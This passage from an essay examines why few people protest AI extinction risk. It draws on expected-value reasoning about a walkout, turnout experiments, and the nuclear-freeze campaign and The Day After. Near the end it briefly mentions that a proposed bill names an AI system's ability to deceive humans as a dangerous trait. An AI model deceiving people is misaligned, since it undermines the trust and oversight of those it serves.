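The chance is the probability that one person's participation changes the outcome. The benefit is how much better the changed outcome would be. The cost includes time, money and lost pay. Duty covers what a person gets from taking part regardless of the outcome, such as the feeling of having done the right thing or the company of friends.

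Kyle, who expects AI to kill everyone, could use the formula to decide whether to join the walkout. The numbers here are invented. Leaving work early would cost him $80. He thinks strict rules would reduce the chance that AI kills him by 10 percentage points, and he values his life at $10 million, so the rules are worth $1 million to him. He thinks there is a one in 100 million chance that his presence will decide whether Congress passes them.

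If he thinks only of himself, the expected benefit of protesting is one cent, so unless he feels a duty to protest, he should stay at work. A warning that persuaded him the rules would do twice as much good would raise that to two cents. This may partly explain why so few people protest after being frightened about extinction. However large the danger to one person, the chance of making a difference is so small that the expected benefit remains negligible.

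The answer changes if he also counts the benefit to others. The rules would protect about 340 million other Americans by the same amount. If he cares about each of them only a thousandth as much as he cares about himself, the benefit he counts is about $340 billion.

| What Kyle counts | His chance of making a difference | Chance × benefit | After the $80 cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only himself | 1 in 100 million | $0.01 | −$79.99 |
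| Himself and other Americans | 1 in 100 million | $3,400 | +$3,320 |
| Himself and other Americans | 1 in 10 billion | $34 | −$46 |
| Himself and other Americans | None | $0 | −$80 |

In 2007 Aaron Edlin, Andrew Gelman and Noah Kaplan used this reasoning to argue that voting can be rational for people who care about others. In a larger country, one vote is less likely to decide the result, but the result affects more people, and these effects roughly cancel out. Appealing to Kyle's concern for his neighbours' children may therefore be better than appealing to his fear for himself.

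The table also shows why it matters whether Kyle thinks success is unlikely or impossible. If his chance is zero, the product is zero however much he cares about others, but a chance so small that it sounds hopeless may still be enough.

The formula also has weaknesses. When the benefit is hundreds of billions of dollars, the answer depends almost entirely on a tiny probability that Kyle can only guess. A small protest could even reduce the chance of success, since a handful of people outside an office might lead a senator to conclude that few voters care. The formula also seems to predict more marchers than there are. Many people care about strangers at least a thousandth as much as about themselves, yet they don't march. Most of them have probably never done such a calculation, and many may not have known that there was a march.

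People's sense of duty is easier to influence than their chance of affecting the outcome. In 2006 Alan Gerber, Donald Green and Christopher Larimer sent letters to tens of thousands of households in Michigan before a primary election. Turnout was about 30 percent among people who got no letter and 38 percent among those whose letter listed who in the neighbourhood had voted before and promised an update afterwards. The letter made staying at home more embarrassing, without making anyone's vote more likely to decide the election. Nobody keeps a public record of who marches against AI, but having a friend waiting to travel to the march with them might have a similar effect on people.

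The same formula helps explain why insiders acted first. A researcher at a leading AI company has a much better chance of influencing it than Kyle does, and a chief executive has a better chance still. Insiders also have more to lose. Coxon gave up a job at a company that was preparing to go public.

### Collective efficacy and being asked

Kyle's chance of making a difference depends on how many other people protest. If only two dozen others turn up, his joining them won't get a law passed, and if a million do, Congress may act whether he comes or not. He matters most when the crowd is near the size at which politicians start to worry, but nobody knows what size that is.

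Collective efficacy, the belief that one's group can succeed, helps with the first of these problems. In 2008 Martijn van Zomeren, Tom Postmes and Russell Spears pooled earlier studies and found that people with this belief were more likely to take part in collective action or say they would. A sense of injustice and identification with the group were linked to participation about as strongly.

But expecting a large crowd can also make people stay at home. Before a democracy march in Hong Kong in 2016, Davide Cantoni and colleagues asked students how many others they expected to take part, then told a random group of them what their classmates were planning. Those who learned that more people would march than they had thought became less likely to go themselves. They may have reasoned that the march no longer needed them. An organiser who tells Kyle that a million people are coming could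 therefore make him less likely to join, and might do better to say that success is possible but needs more people.

Most people need an invitation, and it helps to get one from someone they know. Bert Klandermans and Dirk Oegema studied a town near Amsterdam before a demonstration in The Hague in October 1983 against new nuclear missiles. About three quarters of the residents sympathised with its aims. An organiser, poster, friend or other appeal reached about three quarters of those sympathisers. About one in six of the people reached wanted to go, and about one in three of those actually went:

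0.75 × 0.75 × 0.17 × 0.33 ≈ 0.03

About 3% of residents took part in the demonstration, which was one of the largest in Dutch history. Since even such a successful protest drew a small share of the population, a large gap between how many people agree with a cause and how many march for it is normal, and isn't evidence that those who stayed at home lied to pollsters.

The gap for AI is still much larger. If the 80 million Americans who want companies to stop had gone through the last three steps at the Dutch rates, more than three million would have marched. Distances are greater in the United States, and many of the 80 million probably hold the opinion less firmly than Dutch sympathisers did. But the biggest difference may be in the second step. Dutch churches, unions and political parties had spent years building local peace groups that could invite people, while Irreplaceable was two months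 old in October 2026.

It has started to recruit through other organisations. Its page lists 18 partners for the walkout, and most of them, including National Nurses United, the Women's March and the climate group Sunrise Movement, exist for other causes. A nurse is more likely to come if her union asks her than if she reads a stranger's post. The drawback is a broader message, since these groups care about jobs, water and surveillance as well as extinction.

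### Nuclear war as a precedent

Nuclear war is probably the closest precedent for a warning that everyone might die. Like AI, it is a danger that no household can prevent, and for decades most people believed in the danger but did little about it. Susan Fiske reviewed the research in 1987 and found that Americans typically described nuclear war as horrifying and did not expect to survive it, but seldom thought about it. Most favoured a freeze on nuclear weapons, but most did nothing to bring one about.

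On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri and the slow deaths of the survivors. About 100 million people watched, roughly as many as Coxon's posts reached overnight, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune. Its viewers saw a two-hour film, while many of Coxon's readers may have seen only a sentence. Supporters of disarmament hoped the film would turn the public against nuclear weapons, and some conservatives feared it would.

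The nuclear war film *The Day After* changed opinions very little. William Adams and colleagues surveyed Americans before and after the broadcast and found that their views on defence policy hardly changed. Other audience studies found that viewers thought and worried more about nuclear war. One explanation is that viewers already believed a nuclear war would be terrible, so they learned nothing new about its severity from the film. The film also offered no remedy. Hubinger's estimate may have been more informative, since many people had never heard an employee of an AI company put a number on the danger, but it didn't include anything a listener could do either.

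A warning's effect on one leader can sometimes matter more than its effect on 100 million other viewers, and measuring only average opinion would miss it. President Reagan watched the film at Camp David a few weeks before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". In 1987 he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that eliminated a class of missiles, though he had other reasons to sign it and historians can't measure how much the film contributed. In September 2026, Trump, the person best placed to act on the AI warnings in the United States, called them a hoax.

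The campaign for a nuclear freeze did mobilise people before the film came out. In 1980 the researcher Randall Forsberg drafted a short proposal for the United States and the Soviet Union to both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Supporters took it to town meetings in New England, then to churches, unions and city councils. On 12 June 1982, up to a million people demonstrated in New York. That November the freeze was on the ballot in nine states and won in eight.

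Fear was part of the reason Americans marched in Central Park for a nuclear freeze. Relations with the Soviet Union had worsened, and members of Reagan's administration had talked about surviving a nuclear war. But many Americans had feared nuclear war for decades without marching, and the most frightening broadcast didn't lead to a second march like the one in Central Park. The freeze campaign gave frightened people a one-sentence demand, a local vote to win, and neighbours who invited them to join. Tom Tyler and Kathleen McGraw found a similar pattern in 1983 when they compared peace activists with survivalists. Both groups took the danger seriously, but the activists tended to think that people could prevent a nuclear war, while the survivalists tended to think that they could live through one.

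Irreplaceable's page goes further, saying that a million people filled Central Park in 1982 and that Washington and Moscow then "stepped back from the brink". It leaves out the five years between the two. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding resolution for a freeze in 1983, but the Senate did not. New American missiles arrived in Europe that autumn, and Reagan won 49 states in 1984. The protests may have pushed him towards negotiation, as some historians argue, but the change of leadership in Moscow also mattered. The two governments never adopted the freeze.

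Campaigners on AI also face some problems that the freeze movement did not. Two governments owned nearly all the nuclear weapons, while several companies in at least two countries are building advanced AI. A freeze on warheads took away nothing that voters enjoyed, but people use AI for everyday tasks such as writing emails. Missiles are also easier to define than dangerous AI systems. The Sanders and Casar bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which Roll Call lists as including the ability to deceive humans. That wording could lead to years of legal disputes over which existing chatbots it covers.

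### How long alarm lasts

In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described the issue-attention cycle, in which the public discovers a problem with alarm, hopes for a quick solution, gradually realises how much a solution would require, and loses interest, often while the problem remains. Downs was writing about pollution, but early concern about nuclear weapons fits the pattern well. The historian Paul Boyer showed that Americans worried intensely about nuclear tests in the late 1950s and early 1960s, then largely stopped campaigning after the 1963 treaty that banned tests above ground. Tests continued underground, and the world's stock of warheads kept growing until the 1980s. Boyer thought that people had wrongly taken feeling safer as a sign that the danger had fallen, and that the Vietnam War had taken up much of activists' remaining energy.

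A partial success can therefore end a campaign early. Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and Trump's call for self-regulation could reassure the public in the same way, whether or not they make AI much safer. People may also stop paying attention for no good reason. Fear of surveillance seems to have changed internet searches only briefly after Snowden's leaks. Battiston and colleagues found that reading about AI and jobs had effects that disappeared within about two months.

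Attention, fear and belief can fade at different speeds. Habituation, in which people react less to something the more often they encounter it, affects feelings more than beliefs. In an experiment published in 2023, Raunak Pillai, Lisa Fazio and Daniel Effron texted news headlines about corporate wrongdoing to 607 Americans over 15 days. People rated headlines they had seen repeatedly as more likely to be true than new ones, but they also rated the behaviour described in them as less unethical.

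Something similar may be happening with warnings about AI. Scientists and company heads warned of extinction in 2023, and insiders have repeated the warning several times in 2026. Each repetition may make the claim more familiar and believable but less shocking. A person affected this way would tell a pollster that AI could destroy humanity and then carry on with her day. The experiment was about misconduct rather than danger, so researchers would need to repeat it with warnings about AI. They could also repeat the POLITICO question every few months and ask how often people had thought about the subject in the past week. If people kept believing the claim but thought about it less often, habituation would be a likely reason.

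New incidents can renew people's alarm, but campaigners can't plan for them. Campaigners have more influence over whether people who came once come back. In 2017 Leonardo Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues paid a random selection of Hong Kong students to attend a democracy march and count the crowd around them. A year later, without payment, these students were more likely to march again, but only if the researchers had also paid enough of their fellow students to go the first time. The paid students' political views had hardly changed. They seem to have come back because of the friends they had made or kept by going together. Kyle might march in November because Hubinger's estimate frightened him, but he is more likely to march again the following autumn if he went with people who will ask whether he is coming.
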